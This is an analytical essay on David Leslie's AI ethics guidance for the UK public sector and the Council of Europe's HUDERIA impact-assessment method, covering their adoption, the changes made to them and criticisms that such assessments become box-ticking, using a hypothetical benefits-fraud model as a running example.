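# David Leslie's influence on international responsible AI governance, and its criticisms

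## Leslie's guidance and its spread through UK government, GPAI and standards work

David Leslie is professor of ethics, technology and society at Queen Mary University of London. In 2019 the UK government issued his guide to AI ethics as official guidance for the public sector, and in 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted an assessment method that grew out of his team's work. This field is usually called responsible AI governance. It covers the rules, procedures and roles meant to keep the building and use of AI systems ethical, lawful and accountable. Much of it relies on documents that project teams fill in. A central one is the impact assessment, in which a team identifies whom a system could harm, estimates how severe and how likely the harm would be, and plans what to do about it.

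Before moving into policy, Leslie taught ethics and social studies programmes at Princeton, Yale and Harvard, according to SXSW London's speaker biography, *David Leslie*. He later sat on the bureau of the Council of Europe's first AI committee and has advised its successor since 2022, according to the same biography. He also serves on a UNESCO expert group. For years he worked mainly at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, as director of ethics and responsible innovation research. It is uncertain whether he still holds that post in late 2026. An earlier profile from Queen Mary University of London lists both the directorship and his professorship, but a version of the university's *Professor David Leslie* that includes work from 2026 lists only the professorship.

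There is plenty of evidence that institutions have adopted Leslie's work, but much less that project teams use it or that it has changed AI systems and how they affect people. Adoption doesn't guarantee either, because a ministry can publish a guide that no project team opens, and a team can complete every form in the guide and still build exactly what it had planned.

### The 2019 guide

Leslie (2019) wrote *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* for the civil servants who lead and staff AI projects. Its guidance has three layers, from general values down to office procedure. A hypothetical benefits department can illustrate what each layer requires. The department wants a model to rank new claims by how likely they are to contain fraud or error, so that caseworkers check the most likely ones first.

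The most general layer consists of four "SUM values", so named because they should support, underwrite and motivate responsible work. They are respect for the dignity of individuals, sincere and inclusive connection between people, care for everyone's wellbeing, and protection of justice and the public interest. Leslie built them from bioethics, which mostly safeguards individuals, and from human rights, which adds shared legal and political entitlements. A team uses them at the outset to decide whether the project is ethically permissible. In the benefits department, respect means asking whether a claimant can contest a high ranking, and connection means asking whether the model will replace conversations with caseworkers. Care means considering a family whose money arrives six weeks late because the model put their claim in the queue for checking. Protection means considering both equal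 treatment and the taxpayer's interest in stopping fraud. These considerations conflict. Leslie tells the team to discuss how to weigh them but does not rank them, so two conscientious teams could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

The "FAST Track principles" of fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency come below the values. Leslie treats fairness and sustainability as qualities that a system should have, and accountability and transparency as the means by which outsiders can hold its builders to those qualities.

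Fairness is the most concrete part of the guide. Leslie requires "discriminatory non-harm" as a minimum, which a team must check in the data, the design, the outcomes and the way staff use the results. The benefits model would learn from past investigations, so if investigators used to pick on certain neighbourhoods, it would treat that bias as "ground truth". In the design, the team has to choose a target variable, the measurable thing that the model predicts, and predicting which claims were investigated is very different from predicting which turned out to be wrong. A postcode can also stand in for ethnicity without anyone intending it. If a model is so complex that nobody can confirm that its inferences about people are free of discrimination, Leslie tells teams to choose a more transparent one, which may prevent a department from using the most accurate product on the market.

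Leslie lists six formal definitions of fair outcomes and warns that they conflict. Four require groups to have equal rates of a given result, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, or equal precision (the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly). The other two concern individuals. One requires similar treatment for similarly qualified people, and the other requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to a different group. To see the conflict, suppose two groups each file 1,000 claims, and in both groups the model catches 80% of the wrong claims and mistakenly flags 10% of the correct ones.

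| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are wrong | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Correct claims flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Share of all claims flagged | 17% | 24% |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 67% |

The model has the same error rates for both groups, but it flags a larger share of group B's claims. Its precision is lower for group A, where more than half of the people flagged filed a correct claim. An imperfect model cannot equalize all of these measures when the groups differ in how often their claims are wrong. Leslie leaves the choice of measure to the team, but says it must set out that choice in a plain-language "Fairness Position Statement" and publish it for the people affected.

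Some caseworkers will defer to the ranking because a computer produced it, and others will ignore it because they distrust computers. Leslie asks for training against both habits, and for screens that show staff the model's confidence level and the grounds for it.

Leslie divides accountability into answerability and auditability. Answerability requires an identifiable person who can justify each step, because software cannot be held accountable. Auditability requires records that let a reviewer check what that person did. He prioritises work done before launch over explanations given after something goes wrong. He also points out that fairness, accountability and transparency are already duties under data protection law when a system processes personal data. A department using such a system must therefore meet these duties even if it does not use the guide.

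Sustainability covers both social effects and technical safety, and its main instrument is the Stakeholder Impact Assessment. The team completes the assessment when it formulates the problem, then revisits it between testing and launch and again once the system is running. Leslie's template starts with whom the project will affect and which of them are most vulnerable, then covers the choice of target variable and the effects on individuals and society. If the team finds significant impacts in the first round, it should open the assessment to the public. Before launch it must publish the assessment and set dates for a consultation and a review. That review matters for a benefits model because a change in eligibility rules can alter who applies and what an honest mistake looks like. This is called concept drift, and it may cause a model trained on last year's claims to go wrong.

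To be transparent, the department must then explain itself to a claimant in everyday language. It has to show that it built the model responsibly, say why this claim ranked high, and justify acting on that ranking, none of which a list of statistical weights would do.

The last layer, the process-based governance framework, turns the earlier layers into a work plan in which the team sets out who is responsible for each governance action, at what stage of the project it happens, when follow-up is due and how to record it. In the benefits department, a data engineer might keep the factsheet on the training data's sources, a policy lead might own the impact assessment, and a delivery manager might keep track of when the first review is due. The team records everything in a digital process log, from which the department can release different accounts to claimants, auditors and technical reviewers.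 Leslie allows an exception to disclosure for analytics that could help "bad actors" game the system. In fraud detection that exception is wide, because almost any useful description of the model could also help a fraudster.

Leslie scales these duties to the stakes, so a spam filter needs far less than a system for detecting cancer. He gives outsiders documents to read and chances to comment, but the team that wants to build the system still decides whether the project is permissible, which fairness measure to use and when reviews take place. Later critics of self-assessment focus on this arrangement.

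### Uptake in UK government

The guide appeared in June 2019 as the ethics companion to the UK government's general advice on using AI. The Alan Turing Institute's record for the guide describes a partnership with two government bodies, the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service. Leslie is the guide's sole named author, but much of the work that followed was collaborative.

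*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) builds on the guide's section on explanation. The Turing and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, issued it jointly, with Leslie as a principal co-author. It distinguishes six kinds of explanation: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, how the organisation ensured fairness, how it ensured safety and performance, and what impact the decision may have. A claimant in the benefits example would probably want the first two, the reason for the delay and the name of someone who can review it. This is the closest of the UK documents to enforceable law, since the ICO can penalise organisations that breach data protection duties. However, the guidance is not a statutory code, and organisations can comply with the law in other ways.

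The 2019 guide promised that a workbook of case studies and exercises would follow "shortly", but it took years. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024), the UK's 2021 National AI Strategy made updating the guidance a "key action". The institute did the work between 2021 and 2023, with public funding from the Office for AI and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. It produced eight workbooks: an introduction, two on sustainability, and one each on fairness, data stewardship, safety, transparency and explainability, and accountability. The introductory volume, the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), aims to equip public bodies to adopt the process-based governance framework, so the update kept the 2019 structure and changed the teaching material around it.

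Each workbook is set in a particular public sector and includes instructions for running workshops, so that civil servants can train colleagues themselves. The Alan Turing Institute's website credits Leslie with leading the programme's strategy, vision and core partnerships, Ann Borda with co-leading the programme, and Antonella Perini with leading work with outside partners to pilot it in public sector organisations. The pilots are the best evidence of use in this part of the record. They show that some officials worked through the material in a workshop, but not that a department applied the framework to a live project or that it changed any system.

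Researchers have also cited the workbooks. *Pushing the Limits* (2026), a paper on reforming ethics review for computing research that harms the environment, cites the second sustainability workbook. It also lists a Government Digital Service document called the "Data and AI Ethics Framework", at the web address of the older Data Ethics Framework. Leslie wrote the 2019 guide to supplement the older framework, which dealt with data. Now that the government's framework has AI in its title, departments have less need for a separate supplement.

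The AI Playbook for the UK Government, which the Government Digital Service published in February 2025, updated and replaced a January 2024 framework on generative AI, not Leslie's 2019 guide. It expanded that framework and gives civil servants ten principles, including lawful and ethical use, security and meaningful human control. These principles clearly overlap with Leslie's guide, but the overlap is weak evidence of his influence because nearly every public body's AI principles included the same items by 2025. To show his influence, a later document would have to use his distinctive contributions, which are the staged impact assessment, the published fairness statement and the process log. It is unclear how far the Playbook still relies on the 2019 guide for such detail. A citation would only partly settle the question, since it would not show that teams follow the reference.

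### The Turing Institute's change of direction

While the government was producing its own guidance, the institute behind Leslie's came under government pressure to change direction. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair that its non-defence activity "would need to be reoriented" towards defence, national security and sovereign AI capabilities. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reports that the institute then closed, spun out or completed 78 research projects that did not fit its new direction. The article does not name them. Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* cites Guardian reports that around 50 of the institute's more than 400 employees had learned that their jobs were at risk.

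The Public Policy Programme, which had produced both the guide and the workbooks, lost its leadership in the same months. Pearson's *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI* notes that Helen Margetts, a political scientist at Oxford, directed it until June 2025. By September a peer had asked the government in the House of Lords about the programme's "potential closure", referring to the departure of both co-directors. In the reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), the minister neither confirmed nor denied a closure. He said that the institute was independent and was consulting on focusing on fewer projects.

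The Alan Turing Institute's new direction became firmer in 2026. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, published by UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funds the institute, reported on a midterm review. The reviewers found scientific excellence but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", and they wanted a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. In October, the new chief executive, George Williamson, said national resilience would be the main focus, according to *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026). By the end of November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported "positive progress".

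Anyone can still download the guide and the workbooks, but their upkeep may suffer. Leslie and his colleagues described both as living documents that would improve with feedback from users, which requires a team with time and a budget. The 2019 guide deals largely with models that classify or score people, and the team made most of its updates before generative AI was widely used in government offices. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* (2026) covers the July 2026 decision to dismantle the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the government's digital centre. The officials who might have commissioned another update are therefore changing departments, while the institute that would have written it has turned to other work.

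### Data justice and the Global Partnership on AI

In his work for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that commissions work on responsible AI, Leslie took up the question of who decides to collect data, and for whose benefit. A project team can satisfy every fairness measure in the 2019 guide without addressing this question. Scholars of "data justice" had been asking it for some years, mostly from universities in Europe and North America. In *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), Leslie and colleagues at the Turing set out to widen the discussion to people and traditions outside those regions.

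They organised the subject around six pillars: power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge. Applied to the benefits model, power concerns who can commission such a system and who can refuse it. Equity includes the possibility that the right choice is not to build it. Access concerns who shares in the gains from data, identity concerns the categories into which officials sort people, and participation concerns whether claimants have a say early enough to affect the outcome. Under knowledge, a claimants' group that knows how the benefits office works in practice counts as a source of expertise alongside the data scientists. These questions are harder than those in the impact assessment template, and a delivery manager with a deadline has less power to act on the answers.

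Twelve partner organisations in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania tested and criticised the team's drafts. They included CIPESA in Uganda, the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, ITS Rio in Brazil, Internet Bolivia and the Digital Natives Academy in New Zealand. GPAI published the results in 2022, including practical guides for policymakers, developers and affected communities. GPAI's member governments have no duty to follow its experts' reports, and in 2024 GPAI merged into an integrated partnership with the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies. The Alan Turing Institute's list of its policy impacts includes the explainability guidance, the Council of Europe's adoption and a survey of abuse aimed at footballers, but not the data justice project. The omission suggests, though only weakly, that the project did not change any government's policy, because the institute would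 normally report such a change.

### The AI Standards Hub

Technical standards can have influence that guidance lacks, because buyers write them into contracts and regulators can accept compliance with them as evidence of compliance with the law. The UK's AI Standards Hub opened in 2022 to help people take part in developing standards. The Turing leads it with the British Standards Institution, the national standards body, and the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement. The hub keeps a searchable database of AI standards, trains people, hosts discussions and does research. Committees at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), not the hub, write the standards.

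The AI Standards Hub lists the Turing's director of ethics and responsible innovation research, a post Leslie holds, among its people. This shows only that he is associated with the hub. He has also criticised how standards bodies work, so the association is hardly an endorsement of their output. The Turing's list of policy impacts includes the hub as a whole but no standard attributed to his guide or workbooks.

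The available evidence does not show that any formal standard draws on Leslie's work. ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on AI impact assessment published in 2025, shares a general idea with his 2019 guide. But impact assessment was common in environmental planning and data protection long before either document, and standards committees have many sources to borrow from. Crediting Leslie would require a citation in the standard or a drafting record that leads back to him.

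## The Council of Europe's assessment method: what Leslie's team proposed and what was adopted

The Council of Europe extended Leslie's approach from UK guidance to work related to an international treaty. In 2019 it set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether an AI treaty was feasible and what it should contain. CAHAI finished its feasibility study in December 2020, and its Policy Development Group then outlined an impact assessment: identify the rights a system could harm, assess the impact on them, assess the governance arrangements, and keep monitoring. The group mandated the Alan Turing Institute to turn the outline into a working method, according to the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024).

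Leslie was on both sides of this arrangement, as a member of CAHAI's bureau, the small group that organised the committee's work, and as the first-named of the proposal's six authors. The Council of Europe credits the mandate to the Policy Development Group as a whole, so it is unclear what part, if any, he played in choosing his own institute.

In September 2021, Leslie, Burr and colleagues delivered *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, which contains more than 300 pages of instructions and templates. They called the whole framework HUDERAF and used the name HUDERIA only for the impact assessment within it. The Council of Europe later gave the name HUDERIA to its entire method, which makes the documents easy to confuse.

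### The four parts of the 2021 proposal

A project team begins with a preliminary context-based risk analysis, in which it answers about 70 questions on the system's purpose, data, design and users, then rates the likelihood of each harm on a list. Some answers trigger a moderate, major or prohibitive warning, with a prompt about what to examine later. The benefits department from the previous section would get major warnings almost at once, because it works in the public sector and many claimants belong to vulnerable groups. If the department has not established a legal basis for the model, the form displays "STOP", but the department may still continue with the questionnaire.

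The stakeholder engagement process determines how much say affected people get. Leslie and colleagues distinguish four levels of engagement, which are informing people, consulting them, working with them as partners, and empowering them to make decisions, for instance through a citizens' jury. The method has to suit the goal, so a newsletter isn't enough for a team that aims for partnership. Team members also have to consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. Even when the risk analysis finds no potential harm, the team should at least consult rights-holders and relevant organisations. But if the budget or timetable is too tight for the recommended level of engagement, the team itself decides how to balance that level against these limits and records its reasons.

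In the impact assessment, the team and the people it has engaged examine each harm for its scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long) and remediability (how far the victims can recover). If the benefits model delays a family's payment, the department can pay the arrears, but it can't easily undo an eviction in the meantime. They then agree a mitigation plan, and should prefer avoiding a harm to reducing it, and either of these to restoring or compensating the victims. The plan sets out who will do each task, the time and money committed, and how people can complain. The team tackles the most severe harms first, but has to address all of them.

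The last element is the assurance case, a written argument that links a goal to specific claims and each claim to evidence. Engineers in aviation and energy have long used such arguments to show that a system is safe, and some developers of frontier AI now write them too, calling them safety cases. Leslie and colleagues extended the idea to goals such as fairness, accountability and explainability. The benefits department might set fairness as its goal, claim that the model wrongly flags correct benefit claims equally often in both groups of claimants, and offer its test results as evidence. The figures in the previous section's table would support that claim, but a claimants' organisation could still reject the conclusion, because the flags were less precise for group A. The two sides would then be debating whether equal error rates are enough for fairness, which is much more useful than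 debating whether the department completed its forms.

Leslie's team gives an example of weak evidence. A developer claims that stakeholders approved a design, but it had only posted them the plans, allowed a week for objections and counted silence as consent. An assurance case would put the claim and its evidence side by side, where a regulator or buyer could see them, but it wouldn't stop a developer from doing this.

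### The risk index number

The preliminary analysis also produces a score for each possible harm. The team adds three numbers:

Risk index number = gravity + people affected + likelihood

| Component | Lowest | | | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Minor or moderate: 1 | Serious: 2 | Critical: 3 | Catastrophic: 4 |
| People affected | Up to 10,000: 0.5 | Up to 100,000: 1 | Up to 1 million: 1.5 | Over 1 million: 2 |
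| Likelihood | Unlikely: 1 | Possible: 2 | Likely: 3 | Very likely: 4 |

A total of 5 or below means low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or above very high. The highest score among a system's possible harms determines how much risk management and public engagement the form recommends. If that score is low, the team may focus on particular risks once experts and stakeholders have confirmed the rating. If it is high, the team should apply full diligence and involve stakeholders comprehensively throughout the project.

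In a sample report included in the proposal, discrimination is a critical harm that could affect 10,001 to 100,000 people, and its likelihood is "possible". The top three rows below show what happens to the score when only the likelihood changes.

| Harm | Gravity | People | Likelihood | Total | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, if unlikely | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Low |
| Discrimination, if possible | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Moderate |
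| Discrimination, if likely | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | High |
| Unlikely catastrophe, over 1 million people | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | High |
| Very likely minor harm, over 1 million people | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | High |
| Likely serious harm, up to 10,000 people | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | Moderate |

A one-step change in likelihood moves the same discrimination from moderate to low or high. Before launch, a team often has little data with which to tell "possible" from "likely", and it has an obvious interest in choosing the milder word. The scale also gives 7 to both an unlikely catastrophe and a very likely minor harm when each affects more than a million people, though the two call for quite different preparations. The report lists the component scores, so a careful reader can tell the two cases apart, and the method requires an extra check with experts and stakeholders when a high score rests on a harm being unlikely.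 But the general recommendations are the same for both.

The last row of the table contradicts the proposal's text, in which Leslie and colleagues give a likely "serious" harm to no more than 10,000 people as an example of high risk. Their formula scores this harm at 5.5, which is moderate risk. A "critical" harm would score 6.5 and count as high risk, so they may have used the wrong word. The slip is small, but they chose this borderline case to show how cautious their thresholds were.

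Leslie's team added the numbers instead of multiplying them because, if each rank stands for roughly a fixed multiple of the one below it, the scale is logarithmic, and adding ranks is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. They also deliberately gave more weight to gravity and likelihood than to the number of people affected. As a result, a likely harm to 50,000 people gets the same score as an equally grave but merely possible harm to 5 million, and harm to one person and harm to 10,000 people both add half a point.

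Leslie's team defends the number mainly as provisional. It is based on the worst plausible gravity, following the precautionary principle, and is used only to decide how much work should follow. The assessors then reassess each harm with the people affected, and likelihood becomes a secondary concern at most. Leslie's team cites the technical literature on the faults of risk matrices and describes this later dialogue as a safeguard against coarse results. This is a good answer for scores that are too high, since the extra scrutiny will expose the exaggeration, but it is less convincing for scores that are too low, because a low score reduces the engagement that might have exposed the error. The requirement to confirm low ratings with outsiders helps, provided the assessors follow it.

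### What the Council of Europe adopted

CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), examined a first draft in January 2023. *Introducing the HUDERIA*, a set of slides by Pak, one of the committee's legal advisers, describes the three tiers the CAI settled on: a general duty in the treaty to manage risks and impacts, a non-binding methodology, and a non-binding "model" of practical tools. The Turing Institute advised the Council of Europe's staff and experts on the drafting in 2022 and 2023. Seven states volunteered to pilot the draft, and five of them supplied a real AI use case for the trial in June and July 2024.

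The CAI adopted the methodology on 28 November 2024, and the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, approved it in February 2025. The ministers approved the tools for the context-based risk analysis, now called COBRA, on 25 February 2026. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines the two documents. It keeps many of the 2021 ideas, including much of the wording on stakeholder engagement and the order of preference among mitigation measures, but the obligations are looser.

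| | 2021 proposal | Adopted HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Questionnaire with automatic warnings | COBRA, with illustrative questions |
| Stakeholder engagement | Consultation as a minimum | Optional |
| Mitigation plan | Inside the impact assessment | Separate fourth element |
| Assurance case | Separate fourth element | None |
| Risk score | Fixed formula and thresholds | Authorities or project teams choose a method |
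| Order of work | Connected process across the system's life | Users may reorder or skip elements |
| Legal role | Help organisations comply with a binding framework | Stand-alone guidance without legal effect |

A benefits department could therefore complete COBRA, decide against consulting claimants, rate the risks by its own method, and still be using HUDERIA in a way the Council of Europe allows. The COBRA questions include the example of a government system that determines eligibility for social benefits, but the Council of Europe presents these resources as neither best practice nor minimum standards.

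Some of the changes are improvements. COBRA considers from the start whether a harm is reversible, whereas in 2021 the team considered this only after the initial scoring. The Council of Europe also tells anyone designing a scoring method to consider both grave harms to a few people and slight harms to many, a distinction that the total score used in 2021 could hide. It also added "zero questions" about whether the system suits the problem and whether existing methods would do the job better. For example, the benefits department would have to consider whether extra caseworkers might find more errors than a model would.

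Losing the assurance case matters more, because the adopted process doesn't require anyone to argue, with evidence, that the measures worked. The process ends in a plan, followed by monitoring and periodic review, and the team should record who is responsible for what. If the plan were published, a claimants' organisation could read what the department intended to do about unfair flags, but it might never see the test results.

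The available documents do not explain why the assurance case was left out. The structure Pak presented in July 2024 already did not include it. He listed avoiding "excessive administrative burdens" and leaving room for national authorities among HUDERIA's general goals, but did not connect either goal to the assurance case. The Policy Development Group's original four steps also had no assurance case, although the group had asked for a model that incorporated the assurance of trustworthy AI practices.

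There is more explanation for the missing score. Pak's slides still describe a mechanism that combines scale, scope and likelihood, but by November the committee was only inviting users to consider establishing such a method. The Council of Europe declines to prescribe how much risk management each level of risk requires, on the grounds that systems range from having no effect on rights to being incompatible with them, and that countries and industries regulate them differently.

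The method's relationship to the treaty also weakened, at least on paper. Pak quotes the ministers' instruction to write a methodology "to support the implementation of the Framework Convention". The COBRA preface, approved in 2026, states that HUDERIA has a "facilitative role" but is not a means of implementing the convention. A government that joins the treaty must manage AI risks, but may use HUDERIA, an adapted version or another method to do so.

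The toolkit is still incomplete. In 2024 the CAI planned to finish it during 2025, but the April 2026 publication lists the stakeholder engagement resources and the section on roles and responsibilities as work for another committee, the CDNET, to finish in 2026. In June 2026 the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page still offered only the methodology and COBRA.

### The Ukrainian pilot and the HUDERIA Academy

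*From Treaty to Practice*, by Leslie and Sofia Klymchuk, gives the fullest account of HUDERIA in use. Neither is neutral, since Leslie helped design the method and Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation piloted HUDERIA in 2024 and 2025, starting with a national webinar in September 2024, two months before the CAI adopted the final methodology.

The companies' products included a video analytics platform, assistive technology for people managing autism or recovering from trauma, a career-planning tool, a fitness app that uses computer vision, software that fills in doctors' reports, and a platform for analysing open-source intelligence. Each company had a mentor with legal expertise to help it through the process. Participants also asked for an introduction to human rights, which the organisers provided.

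They asked for a tool for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act alongside HUDERIA, basic human rights training, and more concrete examples of how severe a harm would be for different groups. The last request relates to the missing score, because developers who have to judge severity themselves need examples to compare their cases with. Abstract categories such as "serious" or "critical" would probably not have been enough either.

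Leslie and Klymchuk give too little evidence for their conclusion that, with the right support, rights-based assessment becomes "an end-to-end catalyst for better products". They report no design that a company changed, no harm that an assessment prevented and no figures for the time it took. The pilot had no comparison group or independent evaluation, and the feedback came from the companies, not from patients or people filmed by the video system. The pilot does show that small teams could work through the method with a mentor, though not how they would manage alone. This finding is useful because most such teams couldn't use a method that required a department of human rights lawyers.

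The pilot's one institutional result came in August 2025, when the ministry added HUDERIA to the expertise offered in its AI Sandbox, a programme in which companies can test products with expert support. Leslie and Klymchuk also propose using HUDERIA in public procurement, where it could have more force because a buyer can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier completes an assessment.

The Council of Europe launched the HUDERIA Academy on 16 June 2025 to teach the method through worked examples. The curriculum is for public officials, developers and procurement leads, and the participants came from four continents. Separately, the Council of Europe and the Turing Institute brought private companies together to test whether the method was usable. Leslie and Klymchuk describe the training but do not say how many participants later carried out an assessment.

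### The Framework Convention

The treaty that HUDERIA accompanies is not yet in force, as far as the record shows. The Framework Convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and Albania became its 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). By 23 October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member state, so all three were still missing. The United Kingdom and the United States signed on the opening day but have not ratified the treaty.

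Once in force, the convention will apply in full to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf, so it would cover both the benefits department and a contractor running its model. Under the treaty text published by the Council of the EU, each state must also address the risks from other private companies' use of AI. It can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies directly or take other appropriate measures, and it must declare which it has chosen.

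The declarations so far differ. Norway will apply the obligations to private companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has opted for other measures. A private insurer that ranks its customers' claims with the same kind of model could therefore face different duties in different countries. This is a serious weakness in a human rights treaty, because a person whose claim is delayed has the same interests whoever owns the software. The best argument for the flexibility is that it makes the treaty easier to join. The signatories include the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel, whose laws on companies differ considerably from the EU's, and a uniform rule might have kept some of them out. No state may ignore the private sector, but the phrase "appropriate measures" gives a reluctant government wide discretion.

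The exemption for national security is broader. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though these must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. National defence is outside the convention's scope. Governments can reasonably argue that they would not open intelligence work to a general AI treaty, and that existing human rights obligations still bind them. But the state invoking the exemption also makes the initial judgement about what counts as national security, often in secret, and people under surveillance may never learn that there is something to challenge. The exemption also depends on who uses the software, so if a newsroom and a security service both ran the intelligence platform from the Ukrainian pilot, only the security service could claim it.

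## Whether principles and assessments become box-ticking

Critics of responsible AI governance argue that voluntary methods tend to become box-ticking, with every document complete and the project unchanged. They say this happens because principles such as fairness are too general to settle a dispute, so somebody has to interpret them, usually the team whose project is at stake. They add that no outside body can impose consequences for a self-serving interpretation, and that officials count documents because nobody measures what happens to the people affected.

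All of this could happen in the benefits department without anyone lying. The team chooses equal error rates as its measure of fairness, perhaps because its model already passes that test. It rates the harm from late payments as "serious" rather than "critical", publishes its reasons, receives two comments and launches. A year later the department reports that all its models have impact assessments, but nobody has counted how many families fell behind on their rent because their payments were late.

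### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt (2019) made an early and thorough version of the charge in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. He worked at the Oxford Internet Institute and was affiliated with the Alan Turing Institute, which helped fund the paper. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published principles or values for AI, and reviewers had noticed that many resembled the classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that the resemblance gave them unearned credibility, because principles work in medicine thanks to conditions that AI development lacks.

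Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Developers in private companies owe that duty to shareholders. Medicine also has long-standing professional norms, which doctors have revised after scandals, and ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents that turn principles into everyday practice. A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise, while a software engineer expelled from a professional association can usually keep working.

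Mittelstadt's most important point for Leslie's guide is that people can reasonably disagree about what words such as "fairness" and "dignity" require, and a list of principles hides the disagreement until somebody has to build something. Even if everyone in the benefits department agrees that the model should be fair, for example, the team still has to justify choosing equal error rates over equal precision.

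Leslie's guide partly meets this objection. It requires the team to publish its chosen measure of fairness, so claimants can at least see what they are disagreeing with. It also adds procedures, records and named roles to its principles, and Mittelstadt himself recommends documentation, inclusive design and transparent ethical review. But he also wants independent auditing and binding accountability, which the guide cannot impose. He observes that methods for bringing values into design are mostly procedural. A team using them discusses fairness, but has difficulty showing how far the finished system reflects that discussion.

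A second defence of Leslie is that he wrote for civil servants, who have no shareholders. Mittelstadt accepts that a commitment to public service may be implicit in public institutions, so the contrast with doctors is weaker for civil servants. It still applies in full when a department buys its model from a contractor. Civil servants also face other pressures, such as a minister's promise to cut fraud by a certain date.

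Mittelstadt cites discouraging evidence on professional codes. One study found that the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis found that codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations embedded them in their culture and actively enforced them. Leslie's assessments require a team to do something at several stages, so they may work better than a code that people can read once and forget, but nobody has tested this.

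*Against AI Half Measures*, a later legal critique, is aimed more at lawmakers than at ethicists. It argues that lawmakers often equate accountability with audits, assessments, certifications and similar procedures, when trustworthy AI also needs substantive protections. For the benefits model, an impact assessment would be a procedure, and a ban on delaying a payment solely because of the model's ranking would be a substantive protection. The critique quotes a US government agency's 2023 question to the public about whether accountability practices can have a meaningful impact without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds.

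Substantive rules still need procedures. An inspector can't enforce the ban on delayed payments without records of how caseworkers used the ranking, and Leslie's process log would supply them. This is a good reason to keep the log, but only if there is a rule and an inspector to enforce it.

### The 2021 warnings about HUDERIA

In late 2021, two civil society organisations, Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, applied this kind of criticism to the Council of Europe's plans. Their *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights* was addressed to the Committee of Ministers and to CAHAI, the committee considering an AI treaty. Both organisations supported an impact assessment, which 81% of respondents to the Council of Europe's public survey had chosen as a governance mechanism, but they were worried about what kind of assessment it would be. The paper criticises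 CAHAI's planned scheme, not Leslie, and cites his 2019 guide as an example of a method with high standards of stakeholder engagement and transparency.

They took their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, who describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Publishing an assessment is therefore not enough. If the benefits department publishes its assessment and claimants send in comments, the department has explained itself, but the claimants can't make it change anything. A regulator that could refuse permission to launch would be a forum.

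Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned that an assessment produces a document without committing anybody to act on it, and that an organisation could carry one out in bad faith to justify a system it had already decided to use. They feared that "performative" assessments, in which the forum's role is only cosmetic, could legitimise dangerous technologies and do more harm than good. For example, a claimants' organisation may find it harder to challenge a model once the department can point to a completed human rights assessment.

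Their remedies went well beyond better forms. The table compares the main ones with the adopted method.

| Remedy proposed in 2021 | Position under the adopted HUDERIA |
|---|---|
| Make assessments a legal requirement | Not met: the method is voluntary and has no legal effect |
| Specify events that trigger an assessment | No event creates an obligation |
| Submit assessments to a public body that can demand changes | HUDERIA cannot compel this |
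| Use independent or demonstrably expert assessors | HUDERIA cannot compel this |
| Publish results and let outsiders contest them | HUDERIA cannot compel this |
| Give vulnerable groups real decision-making power, such as a veto | Engagement itself is optional |
| Let public bodies buy only systems with an effective assessment | No such condition, though Leslie and Klymchuk favour using HUDERIA in procurement |
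| Cover the system's whole life | Largely met in design, through regular review |
| Run pilots and study their effects on affected communities | Partly met: states ran pilots, but the Ukrainian feedback came from companies |
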